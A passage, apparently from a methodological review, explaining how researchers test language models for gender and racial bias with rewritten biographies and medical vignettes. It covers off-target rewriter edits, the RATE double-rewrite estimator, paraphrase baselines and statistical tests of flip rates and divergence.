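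Kohler-Hausmann thinks these solutions miss the real difficulty, which is conceptual rather than practical. She regards race as a system of social meanings that grew out of slavery, segregation and other institutions, rather than a trait added to an otherwise neutral person. The same credential can therefore mean different things for different applicants. If a researcher lists a high school diploma on both a Black applicant's résumé and a white applicant's, an employer who knows how unequal segregated schools are may value the two diplomas differently. To choose a school that would make them equivalent, the researcher has to know that history and judge what is fair to compare.

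Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument about sex, based on the difference between causing something and being part of it. A thrown rock causes a window to break, but Sunday Mass and the authority of the Pope are part of what Catholicism is, not causes or effects of some separate Catholic ingredient. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to temple on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex, such as typical choices of department and career, are part of what sex means in our society. If they are right, a researcher can't cleanly separate e from c. In a biography, the same sentence about five years at home with small children may suggest something different about "Mark" than about "Nancy".

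In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the argument to perceptions. They imagine a society that believes in witches, and an experimenter who shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. Giving her a pointed hat and warts changes how people understand the whole scene. They see a witch casting a spell, where they would otherwise see a woman waving a branch and talking to herself.

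They conclude that because names that sound Black also trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records, researchers studying race have to decide whether these beliefs are part of perceiving race or a separate influence. Adding the same wealthy neighbourhood to every biography might remove a distortion or part of the effect under study. More data alone can't settle this, because the answer also depends on what the researcher takes race to be and which differences in treatment would be unjust.

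Even with these objections, a researcher can measure the effect of changing a name. If changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" in the same biographies lowers the average salary by $1,000, and the difference is too consistent to be chance, then the change of name caused it. The $1,000 includes any effect the name had on how the model interpreted the rest of the text. The objections apply to the further claim that the $1,000 is the effect of race alone. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion without any theory of race or sex. It argues that the effect of a variable such as gender is not well defined until someone specifies the wording that expresses it. A researcher can therefore isolate a model's response to particular words in particular texts, and should describe the result that way.

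Calling that response discrimination requires a further argument. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that correspondence experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they persuade people because most of us already agree that applicants with the same credentials should be treated the same. Few people would dispute this for two nurses with identical biographies. Her other example is harder. A man and a woman with identical résumés apply for a job wearing identical skirts, and the man is less likely to get an offer. The employer has responded to the applicant's sex, but whether this is discrimination depends on what a workplace may fairly expect men and women to wear.

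## Does the rewriter change other content, and can the error be cancelled?

In the dentist's biography, GPT-4o changed three pronouns and almost nothing else, but language models often edit more than they are asked to. When a user asks them only to correct grammar, they routinely make other changes to improve the flow, according to *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026). They also over-edit computer code. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) analysed 530 repairs in which five leading models fixed the fault but rewrote much more of the program than necessary. For example, a model might add protective checks or change how the program handled its data, as if the user had asked for sturdier code. Telling the models to preserve the original code helped.

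### Kinds of off-target edit

Off-target edits to a biography fall into roughly five kinds, though one edit can belong to several. The table shows made-up examples of changes to Nancy Lee's biography.

| Kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | years of experiance | years of experience |
| Tone | has years of experience | brings extensive experience |
| Length | graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998 | a 1998 honours graduate of Lehigh University |
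| Dropped or added fact | graduated with honours in 1998 | graduated in 1998 |
| Emphasis | experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes | experience in patient support and education, including for diabetes and weight loss surgery |

Research on medical records gives some idea of how often facts disappear. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that remove names and other identifying details from clinical notes. In 204 referral letters, Llama 3.3 removed about 1.6% of the tokens it should have kept. A computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 of these removals and found that 89 changed clinically relevant information, 67 of them seriously. In hospital discharge summaries, the figure was 252 out of 500. A rewriter could similarly damage a neurologist's biography by mistaking the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's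 disease" for a colleague's name and removing it.

Changes of emphasis are harder to spot because the text may still contain every fact. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem and colleagues had four models summarise the same résumés under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. The models had to call every applicant "they". Each summary had three factual sentences and a final one about how well the applicant suited the job. The facts stayed largely the same under every name, but the final sentence sometimes changed. For one applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier that measures how strongly a text presents someone as taking charge gave the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90.

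Large changes like this were uncommon and did not consistently favour any group. Most occurred in summaries that also changed a lot when the model ran again with the same name, and for GPT-4o-mini, changing the name made little more difference than rerunning the model. These changes could still affect a decision. When GPT-4o-mini rated applicants out of ten from only the final sentence of Gemma's summaries, ratings differed by at least two points across the eight names in 14% of cases, compared with 5.4% when it read the full résumés.

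### Errors that differ between men and women

Rewriting errors that lower everyone's recommended salary by the same amount leave the residual gap unchanged. But if the errors lower women's recommended salaries by $500 and men's by $300, the gap grows by $200. Collecting more biographies would make the estimate more precise without removing that $200. The researcher also couldn't tell it apart from bias in the tested model or a real difference in experience.

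This can happen even when the rewriter applies the same rule to everybody. Suppose it corrects every typing error, and the tested model recommends $200 more when a biography has none. If 30% of men's biographies and 10% of women's contain errors, the corrections raise the men's average by $60 and the women's by $20. The residual gap then grows by $40, although the rewriter never used anyone's gender.

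A model can also make different changes depending on the gender in the text. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) found this in *Intervention Lens* when they swapped the gender of biographies from *Bias in Bios*. They converted each biography into a list of numbers representing its meaning, shifted the numbers towards the other gender, and used a specially trained model to turn the result back into text, rather than prompting a model to edit the words. "Dr." often became "Ms" in biographies changed from male to female, while words such as "developer" and "managers" became more common in those changed from female to male. People found the originals significantly more readable than the female-to-male versions, but had no significant preference between the originals and the male-to-female versions.

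Avitan and colleagues also tried to erase gender from the numbers that represent the text. Raters thought that 11% of the women's biographies described men before the erasure, and 66% afterwards.

This method alters much more of a text than a good prompted rewriter would. A classifier predicted occupations with 86.4% accuracy when trained on the original biographies, but only 81.5% when trained on biographies that had been put through the conversion without changing the gender. The size of the errors is therefore weak evidence about GPT-4o. The direction of the errors is more worrying, because a prompted model may have learned the same stereotypes.

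### How a name could leave a trace

A rewriter must process a name and pronouns to remove them, so they could influence the words it chooses elsewhere. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, found that names influence the words models choose when writing résumés in German.

They took 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company and combined each with 40 names, ten each for German men, German women, Turkish men and Turkish women. Each model wrote a résumé for every pair of profile and name, 1,200 in total. Because the profiles were identical for every name, any systematic difference between groups had to come from the names.

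Leininger and colleagues then removed the names and personal details. They also replaced gendered job titles, so "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", and both "Kaufmann" (salesman) and "Kauffrau" (saleswoman) became "Kauf-mann/-frau". They trained a simple classifier to guess the original name's gender or ethnicity from how often each word appeared. They tested it on profiles not used in training and repeated this with 30 different splits of the data. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

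| Model that wrote the résumés | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.825 | 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.877 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.670 | 0.500 |

The classifier relied mainly on "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered alternatives, "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau", in men's résumés. The neutralising program merged those two words into one but left "Fachkraft" unchanged, so the text still showed whether the model had chosen "Fachkraft" or a gendered word. Merging all three would remove the strongest clue but leave others, such as Gemini's more frequent use of "Profi" (a pro) for men.

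The same thing could happen in English. Suppose a rewriter changes "chairwoman" to "chair" but leaves "chairman", and a word list later changes "chairman" to "chairperson". Every biography now uses a gender-neutral title, but "chair" indicates a woman and "chairperson" indicates a man.

The models in this study generated résumés from questionnaires and were told to make realistic assumptions about missing details. A rewriter, by contrast, starts with finished sentences and has much less freedom, so any trace it leaves of a name should be fainter. The study therefore shows one way a rewriter that sees a name could leave a trace of it, but does not establish that GPT-4o did so in the *Bias in Bios* experiment.

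A similar design could test a rewriter directly. A researcher would submit each biography twice, once as written and once with the name and gendered words swapped, and compare the two neutral texts. They should differ only as much as repeated runs on the same text do. If the rewriter keeps "led" for Mark but changes it to "helped lead" for Nancy, the comparison will show it.

### Rewriting twice

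Reber and colleagues instead accept that the rewriter will make errors, and they try to make those errors cancel. Their method is called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators).

They first showed that reversing a rewrite does not undo it. They asked GPT-4o to switch the sentiment of a set of chatbot responses between positive and negative, and then to switch it back. If GPT-4o had changed only the sentiment, a reward model would have given the final versions the same spread of scores as the originals. The spread shifted, so GPT-4o must have changed something else.

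Their solution is to leave the original out of the comparison. Let W be the attribute under study, which is 1 if a text has it and 0 if not. Let Re(y, w) be the rewrite of text y that sets W to w, and let R be the score. For a text that starts with W = 1, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a text that starts with W = 0, it is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

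RATE averages δ over all the texts.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did. One of these reviews received the following scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
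| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives −2.0, which would suggest that the reward model gives lower scores to text that starts with a vowel. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the second rewrite's gives 0, which is correct. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typing errors, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

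In another test, they estimated how a review's length affected a sentiment classifier, where the true effect should be close to zero. They varied the mix of reviews until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then gave a large false effect. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, while RATE's stayed steady. They also used 5,148 responses to estimate how helpfulness affected a reward model, where the true effect was probably not zero. RATE's estimate was more stable than the simple comparison's there too.

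The correction also matters for reward models in actual use. For several leading ones, simple comparisons estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. The method is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

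### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. First, the rewriter's off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Second, those changes shift the score by an amount that does not depend on the attribute. The score is then A(W, Z) + B(ξ), where W is the attribute, Z is everything else the rewriter never alters, and ξ is everything it might alter by accident.

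For a text that starts with W = 1, the version rewritten twice scores A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂) and the version rewritten once scores A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁). If ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, B(ξ₂) − B(ξ₁) averages to zero, leaving A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the attribute.

Both assumptions could fail for biographies. If a rewriter changes "Dr." to "Ms." for women but never to "Mr." for men, its errors depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the tested model penalises typing errors more in a woman's biography than in a man's, the errors and the attribute interact. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as conditions under which the method is sure to work and do not argue that they always hold.

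The proof also treats a second rewrite as no different from a first. If every pass shortened a biography by 5%, a text rewritten twice would be about 5% shorter than one rewritten once, and the difference would not cancel. Errors can accumulate over repeated edits. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked models to edit long documents and then undo the edits, up to ten times. All nineteen models lost more content as the number of round trips increased.

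### Using RATE on biographies

A researcher can adapt RATE to a bias test by replacing the reward with the tested model's answer, such as a salary. To measure how male and female words in Nancy Lee's biography affect the recommended salary, the researcher would have GPT-4o write a male version, rewrite that version as female, and compare the tested model's recommendations for the two rewrites.

Replacing "she" with "they" erases the original gender, so a second rewrite cannot restore "she" from the text alone. The researcher has to supply Nancy Lee's gender from the dataset's label. If the biography mentions other people, GPT-4o may also have to guess which "they" refers to her. Restoring pronouns can therefore cause mistakes that removing them does not, which breaks the assumption that errors are the same in both directions. Both versions in the comparison must still come from the rewriter,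 because using the original biography as the gendered version would bring back the problem with typing errors.

One way to arrange this is to have GPT-4o make a neutral version of each biography and then write a male and a female version from it. Both versions would then have gone through GPT-4o twice. Errors in the shared neutral text would affect them equally, though GPT-4o could still add a stereotype to one of them in the final step. Inserting names and pronouns by rule instead would prevent that.

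The text also has to express the attribute clearly enough for the rewriter to reverse it. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o switch the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then switch it back, the question ended up asking whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Most biographies in *Bias in Bios* have a clear grammatical gender, so this should rarely be a problem for pronouns. Ethnicity is harder, because a rewriter told to make a biography "sound Hispanic" would have to invent the evidence.

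RATE estimates a cue effect. It cannot correct the residual gap, which compares biographies of different people, because further rewriting cannot show what the rewriter did differently to men's and women's texts. The researcher has to compare the rewrites with the originals to find those differences.

### Checking the rewrites

A simple first check is to count the changed words and subtract the changes that the instructions required. If a 100-word biography contains three pronouns and the rewriter changed nine words, the instructions did not require six of those changes, or 6% of the text. The researcher should calculate this percentage separately for men and women. An average of 2% for men and 6% for women would be more worrying than 6% for both.

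Semantic similarity scores are a poor substitute because they are designed to ignore differences in wording. *GeNRe* (2025), a study of gender-neutral rewriting in French, acknowledges this problem and uses such a score only alongside measures of wording. Two of its models scored 98.1 out of 100 for similarity even though they got more than 5% of the words wrong.

To check whether the rewriter changed any facts, a researcher can list the degrees, institutions, dates, jobs and awards in each version and compare the lists. Laban and colleagues wrote a program of this kind for each of 52 types of document. Their recipe program compares ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, while reordering the ingredients has no effect. General measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in these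 scores.

Some bias audits nevertheless rely on a model to check that the meaning hasn't changed. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to compare call transcripts before and after editing. Models may judge shorter passages better. Aghakasiri and colleagues gave Llama 3 matching 20-token chunks and asked whether the edit had altered anything clinically meaningful. In referral letters, its answers correlated at 0.78 with human judgements, compared with −0.34 for an older measure that only detected changes in the likely diagnosis. In discharge summaries, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.04, so even the better measure could not replace human readers.

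A check that compares the texts in only one direction can also miss changes. Nghiem and colleagues used MiniCheck, a program that estimates whether a source supports a given sentence. It can catch a degree that the rewriter added, but not one that it left out, because the original text still supports every remaining sentence. Running the program again with the two texts swapped would help catch omissions.

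Human reviewers need strict instructions. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) told its reviewers to accept a rewrite if it kept the core meaning, even if some details differed. In its example of an acceptable rewrite, a seminar that gave a woman the confidence to move forward becomes a "woman-to-woman seminar" after which she felt motivated. This standard may be fine for judging whether a model can change gender, but the same rewrite in a biography would add one fact and lose another.

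Fryer and colleagues used a more demanding scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the model had removed the sensitive reference and changed nothing unnecessarily. At least two people rated each text without knowing which method had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. Only 14% of the language model's rewrites scored 4 and met the other requirements. The researchers used a 2022 model and encouraged it to vary its wording, so a current model with strict instructions should do much better. For biographies, it would also make sense to mask names and gendered words in both versions, so that reviewers don't judge the same omission differently for men and women. The report on the *Bias in Bios* experiment mentions no such safeguard in its check of all 560 biographies.

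### How often do current models make mistakes?

The closest available figures come from related tasks. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) examined a program that removes identifying details from CVs before a model scores them. In 300 CVs, it removed every email address, 96.6% of surnames and 87.9% of phone numbers. The surname rate was this high only because the researchers had fixed a fault that made the program entirely miss names with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace".

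Laban and colleagues tested a wider range of changes. The table gives the average percentage of content that remained after a model edited a document and then undid the edit.

| Model | After one round trip | After ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

These tasks were much harder than replacing pronouns. In one, the model had to split a charity's accounts into files by type of expense and then merge them again. The documents were thousands of tokens long, and each model also received several irrelevant ones. Models made fewer errors with shorter documents and more local edits, so rewriting a 100-word biography should cause far fewer errors than the table suggests. The difference between GPT-4o and the newer models is still a good reason not to use GPT-4o as a rewriter today.

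Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a word count can reveal, but the strongest ones mostly replaced correct content with incorrect content. About 80% of the total loss came from occasional round trips in which a model lost at least ten points at once. A small sample can easily miss such errors. If one biography in a hundred contained a serious mistake, a random sample of 50 would include no serious mistakes about 60% of the time. It is therefore safer to run the automatic comparison on every biography and have people read all those with unexplained changes.

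## Would any small edit have changed the answer as much?

A model may change its answer after an edit because the edit changed a person's gender, or simply because the text is different. Yang and colleagues tried to tell these causes apart with 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset. They left out questions where the patient's gender was medically relevant, swapped the gendered words in the rest, and measured the flip rate, the share of answers that changed. The flip rate was 14.9% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

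They then left the patient's gender unchanged and had GPT-5.2 reword one randomly chosen sentence in each question, changing about as many tokens as the swap had. The flip rate was 14.1%, and the 0.8-point difference from the swap's rate could easily be chance. Someone who saw only the swap's flip rate might have concluded that the patient's gender affects one diagnosis in seven.

The result was less clear for a 70-billion-parameter version. The swap changed 7.4% of its answers and the paraphrases changed 6.0%, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Gender itself may therefore have had a small effect on the larger model's answers.

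The second figure in each pair is a paraphrase baseline, which measures the change caused by rewording a similar share of the text without altering its meaning. It shows how large an effect to expect from accidental changes to the text, which double rewriting is meant to cancel out.

### Every edit is a bundle

Yang and colleagues explain the problem with a term from epidemiology, the compound treatment. To tell a model that a patient is female, a researcher has to choose some wording, such as "Gender: female" on a form, "a 28-year-old woman", or "she" throughout. Each choice also changes the grammar and the mix of common and rare words. The model responds to all of these changes together, so wording the same fact differently could produce a different effect.

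A researcher can deal with this by limiting the claim to one exact wording, or by trying many wordings and checking that the result holds for all of them. Yang and colleagues instead test whether the edit changes the model's answers more than harmless edits of the same size do.

To match the paraphrase to the original edit in size, they count the tokens that the original edit inserted, deleted or replaced, and divide by the length of the text. GPT-5.2 then gets up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase whose share of changed tokens is within half a percentage point of the original edit's. One text is a 58-token message from a patient whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing. Swapping the patient's gender changes one token, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

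The matching is necessary because larger edits change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, and 14% when they altered 60%.

Flip rates miss any shift too small to change the final answer, so Yang and colleagues also compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each answer. If P(k) is the probability of answer k before the edit and Q(k) is its probability afterwards, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

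JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)],

where M(k) is the average of P(k) and Q(k), and the sums run over all the possible answers. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a gender swap lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, and a paraphrase lowers it from 95% to 93%. The answer is "yes" every time, but the divergence is 0.021 for the swap and 0.001 for the paraphrase. Yang and colleagues subtract the second figure from the first for every text, then test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

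### The MedPerturb vignettes

They applied this method to a published claim about medical advice. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B swap or remove the gender markers in descriptions of patients, with instructions to change nothing else. They also had it make some descriptions more hesitant and others more colourful. Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient should manage at home, come in to see a clinician, or have a test or referral. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that the gender and style edits influenced the models more than the people, but they had no paraphrases to compare the edits with.

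Yang and colleagues added paraphrases for 100 of the original descriptions and tested two Llama 3.1 models. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures of change and two models. After correction for the number of tests, five were significant, all for the colourful style on the smaller model. Neither swapping nor removing gender words had a detectable effect. Removing them never changed more answers than paraphrasing did, and in most cases it changed fewer, by one or two percentage points.

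A paraphrase can change the meaning, which would make the baseline too high. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a second baseline, in which they left the description intact and added "A family member came with me to the appointment" before it. The gender edits had no detectable effect beyond this baseline either.

The original comparison between models and people has another weakness. Gourabathina and colleagues measured stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer before an edit reveals about the answer after it. This measure depends on how varied the answers are as well as how stable they are. A model that answers "yes" for 99 patients out of 100 and never changes an answer scores 0.056. A student who answers "yes" for half the patients, then changes a fifth of the answers, equally in both directions, scores 0.19. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B recommended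 a test or referral for 99% of patients. Some of the reported gap between models and people may therefore come from the models' uniform answers. On the other hand, different students read the different versions of each case, which should have made people look less stable than they were.

In September 2026, four months after Yang and colleagues' paper, the MedPerturb group repeated its claim in a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The study used GPT-4o to edit the cases and replaced the medical students with qualified physicians. It doesn't cite Yang and colleagues or include a paraphrase baseline. The table shows how often physicians and models gave the right answer about whether a patient needed to see a clinician. An answer counts as right if it matches the majority view of three physicians who read the original case.

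| | Original | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 94.0% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 89.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.7% | 79.1% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.8% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% | 69.8% | 65.9% |

Some of these drops are far larger than the physicians'. But for the models with the largest drops, swapping gender and removing it caused drops of about the same size. Much of the drop may have come from having GPT-4o rewrite the cases, since the originals had not been rewritten.

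To check whether the edits had changed something medically important, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after the edit. Averaged over the gender and tone edits, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. This makes it less likely that the edits changed the medical facts, but the models might have done just as badly on paraphrases of the same length.

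### Professors and nurses

A gender effect sometimes remains even when compared with a paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 *Bias in Bios* biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They swapped the gendered words and asked two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse.

Here they expected the effect to run in a particular direction, so they used a regression that keeps track of it:

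y(swapped) − y(paraphrased) = β·d + ε.

In this equation, y is the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". d is +1 if the swap made the biography female and −1 if it made it male, and ε is whatever the swap doesn't explain. A negative β means female words make the model favour "nurse".

The estimate was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one, far too consistent to be chance. Because only the gendered words changed, the shift is a cue effect. For a model evenly split between the two occupations, a shift of this size would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

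The models were rarely close to evenly split. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 from one biography to another, and a drop of 0.5 from 15 still leaves the probability of "professor" above 99.9999%. The gender swap therefore changed the answer only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, this difference was 0.3 points for the smaller model, which could be chance, but its β was still clearly negative at −0.55.

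Telling a professor from a nurse is easy, so the shift had almost no practical effect here. It might matter more for two similar occupations, or for a decision where the model gives the options similar probabilities.

### How a consistent effect can stay hidden

The regression detects something that the flip rate and the divergence can miss. Suppose a model recommends salaries for four biographies, and we record how each recommendation changes after a paraphrase and after a swap to female words (these figures are invented):

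| Biography | Change after paraphrase | Change after swap to female |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 2 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 3 | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 4 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Average size, ignoring direction | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average change | $0 | −$1,000 |

The swap cost every woman $1,000, while the gains and losses from paraphrasing averaged out to zero. A test that measures only the size of each change would miss this difference and show no larger effect from the swap than from a paraphrase.

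Small effects on yes-or-no answers are especially easy to miss. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, studied how often models change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. For six models making clinical decisions, pairs of identical runs disagreed between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. They then worked out how much a real effect adds to this. If a model says "yes" with probability p for a man's text and q for the woman's version, the expected flip rate between them is

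p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

Half of the part in square brackets is the rate at which two answers to the same version differ, averaged over the two versions. The gender effect adds only its square to the flip rate. If a model recommends a hospital visit 50% of the time for a man and 60% of the time for the same patient described as a woman, the effect is 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the flip rate. Two answers to the man's version differ in 50% of pairs, and an answer to the man's version differs from an answer to the woman's version in exactly 50% of pairs too. A researcher who compared those two figures would see no effect, although the model is ten percentage points more likely to recommend a hospital visit for the woman.

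Counting the changes in each direction fixes this. If a gender swap changes 30 answers, 25 from "no" to "yes" and 5 from "yes" to "no", chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in 10,000. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a version of this calculation called McNemar's test. It has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a model that favours women in some cases and men in others, so both kinds of test are worth running.

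None of the five measures in the MedPerturb reanalysis shows whether "yes" became more or less likely. The tests were also small. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average divergence after a gender swap exceeded the paraphrase baseline by 0.003 on one question and 0.006 on another, and neither difference was significant with 100 cases. In the *Bias in Bios* experiment, an excess of 0.004 to 0.005 was highly significant with 4,472 biographies. The models and tasks differ, but the medical tests could plausibly have missed an effect of that size.

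The same concern applies to Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues introduced this dataset in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They had Claude 2.0 make decisions in 70 invented scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job. They varied the person's age, race and gender and compared each result with the one for a 60-year-old white man. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and was less favourable to people over 60.

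Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the scenarios in many styles, including the first person, lists of pros and cons, and emotional language, and found that the pattern held. This is good evidence that it didn't depend on one way of writing the scenario.

Yang and colleagues ran the scenarios on two Llama 3.1 models and found similar patterns. On the larger one, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts changed the answers significantly more than matched paraphrases did.

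Again, none of the measures captured the direction of the change. Yang and colleagues explain that their regression was poorly suited to this case because every contrast runs one way from the same reference person. They could still have subtracted each paraphrase's change in log-odds from the demographic edit's change and tested whether the average difference was zero. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds about as often as they lowered them, an average rise of 1.00 from the demographic edit could well have been statistically significant. They describe the result as a reanalysis on a different model that does not contradict the original finding.

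The effects of paraphrasing don't always average out to zero, however, so a test of direction needs a baseline too. Yang and colleagues also reran an older study of pain treatment on GPT-2, using 50 cases from the Q-Pain dataset. Paraphrasing significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 comparisons. When they used regression to compare Asian with white patients, they found a significant difference against a baseline that added one fixed sentence, but almost none against matched paraphrases.

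### When is "no effect" a finding?

A test can fail to find an effect because there isn't one or because the test is too weak. To check that their method could detect a very strong effect, Yang and colleagues asked the models "Is this patient male?" before and after a gender swap. The smaller model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, far more than after paraphrasing. This shows that the method can detect a very strong effect, but not how small an effect it can detect.

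To show that an effect is absent or negligible, a researcher has to choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the data rule out anything larger. Young and Matthews (2026) did this in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, using 17 models, the Q-Pain cases and six new cases. Every difference in pain ratings between patients of different races and sexes was reliably smaller than one point on a 0–10 scale. For opioid decisions, one of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. They therefore report detecting no difference in those decisions, but don't claim that there is none.

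Another approach is to plant a bias of known size in the data and see whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models rank applicants who differed in quality as well as name, and altered some of the rankings. When they planted a disadvantage of 0.50 positions, their analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found that being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, roughly as much as any demographic difference they measured.

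Nobody has planted biases of known size in the MedPerturb texts, but Yang and colleagues simulated effects using the models' real probabilities and found that the divergence detected moderate effects much more reliably than the flip rate or mutual information. They acknowledge that their medical datasets were small and that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning. Changing "somewhat" to "fairly" is harmless, but a slightly different description of a symptom could reasonably change a diagnosis. Such paraphrases raise the baseline and make a real gender effect harder to detect.

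The more sensitive measures also require the probabilities behind each answer, which companies don't provide for some models, including Claude. A salary test like Nghiem and colleagues' partly avoids this problem, because a recommended salary can rise or fall by a small amount. To test the effect of removing the gendered words from the dentist's biography, a researcher could compare it with a version that keeps each "his" but replaces three other words with synonyms. Subtracting the average salary change after paraphrasing from the average change after neutralising, over many biographies, would estimate the effect of the gendered words.

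## What clues to gender and ethnicity remain, and do models act on them?

Replacing three pronouns in the dentist's biography leaves every other clue to the dentist's gender in place. Some researchers measure this leakage by training a classifier to guess gender or ethnicity from the neutral text. Others change a clue and check whether the tested model's decision changes.

The two results can disagree. A classifier may guess that Nancy Lee is a woman because most nurses are, even if her gender makes no difference to the salary the tested model recommends. Conversely, a simple classifier may learn nothing from a women's college that appears in only one biography, but a large language model may recognise the college and act on it.

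### How well can a classifier guess gender?

In an early test, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies in *Bias in Bios* and trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. On the full dataset, a classifier could have done well by guessing "woman" for every nurse and "man" for every surgeon, so they took 1,000 men's and 1,000 women's biographies from each of the 21 occupations that had at least that many of each in the training data. Random guesses would be right half the time. A classifier that used only which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%.

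The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". A stricter rewriter would remove "husband" and "mother", which would probably lower the accuracy. "Women" is harder to deal with because it may refer to a doctor's patients or a lawyer's clients. De-Arteaga and colleagues also plotted how strongly every word correlated with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated words would be infeasible.

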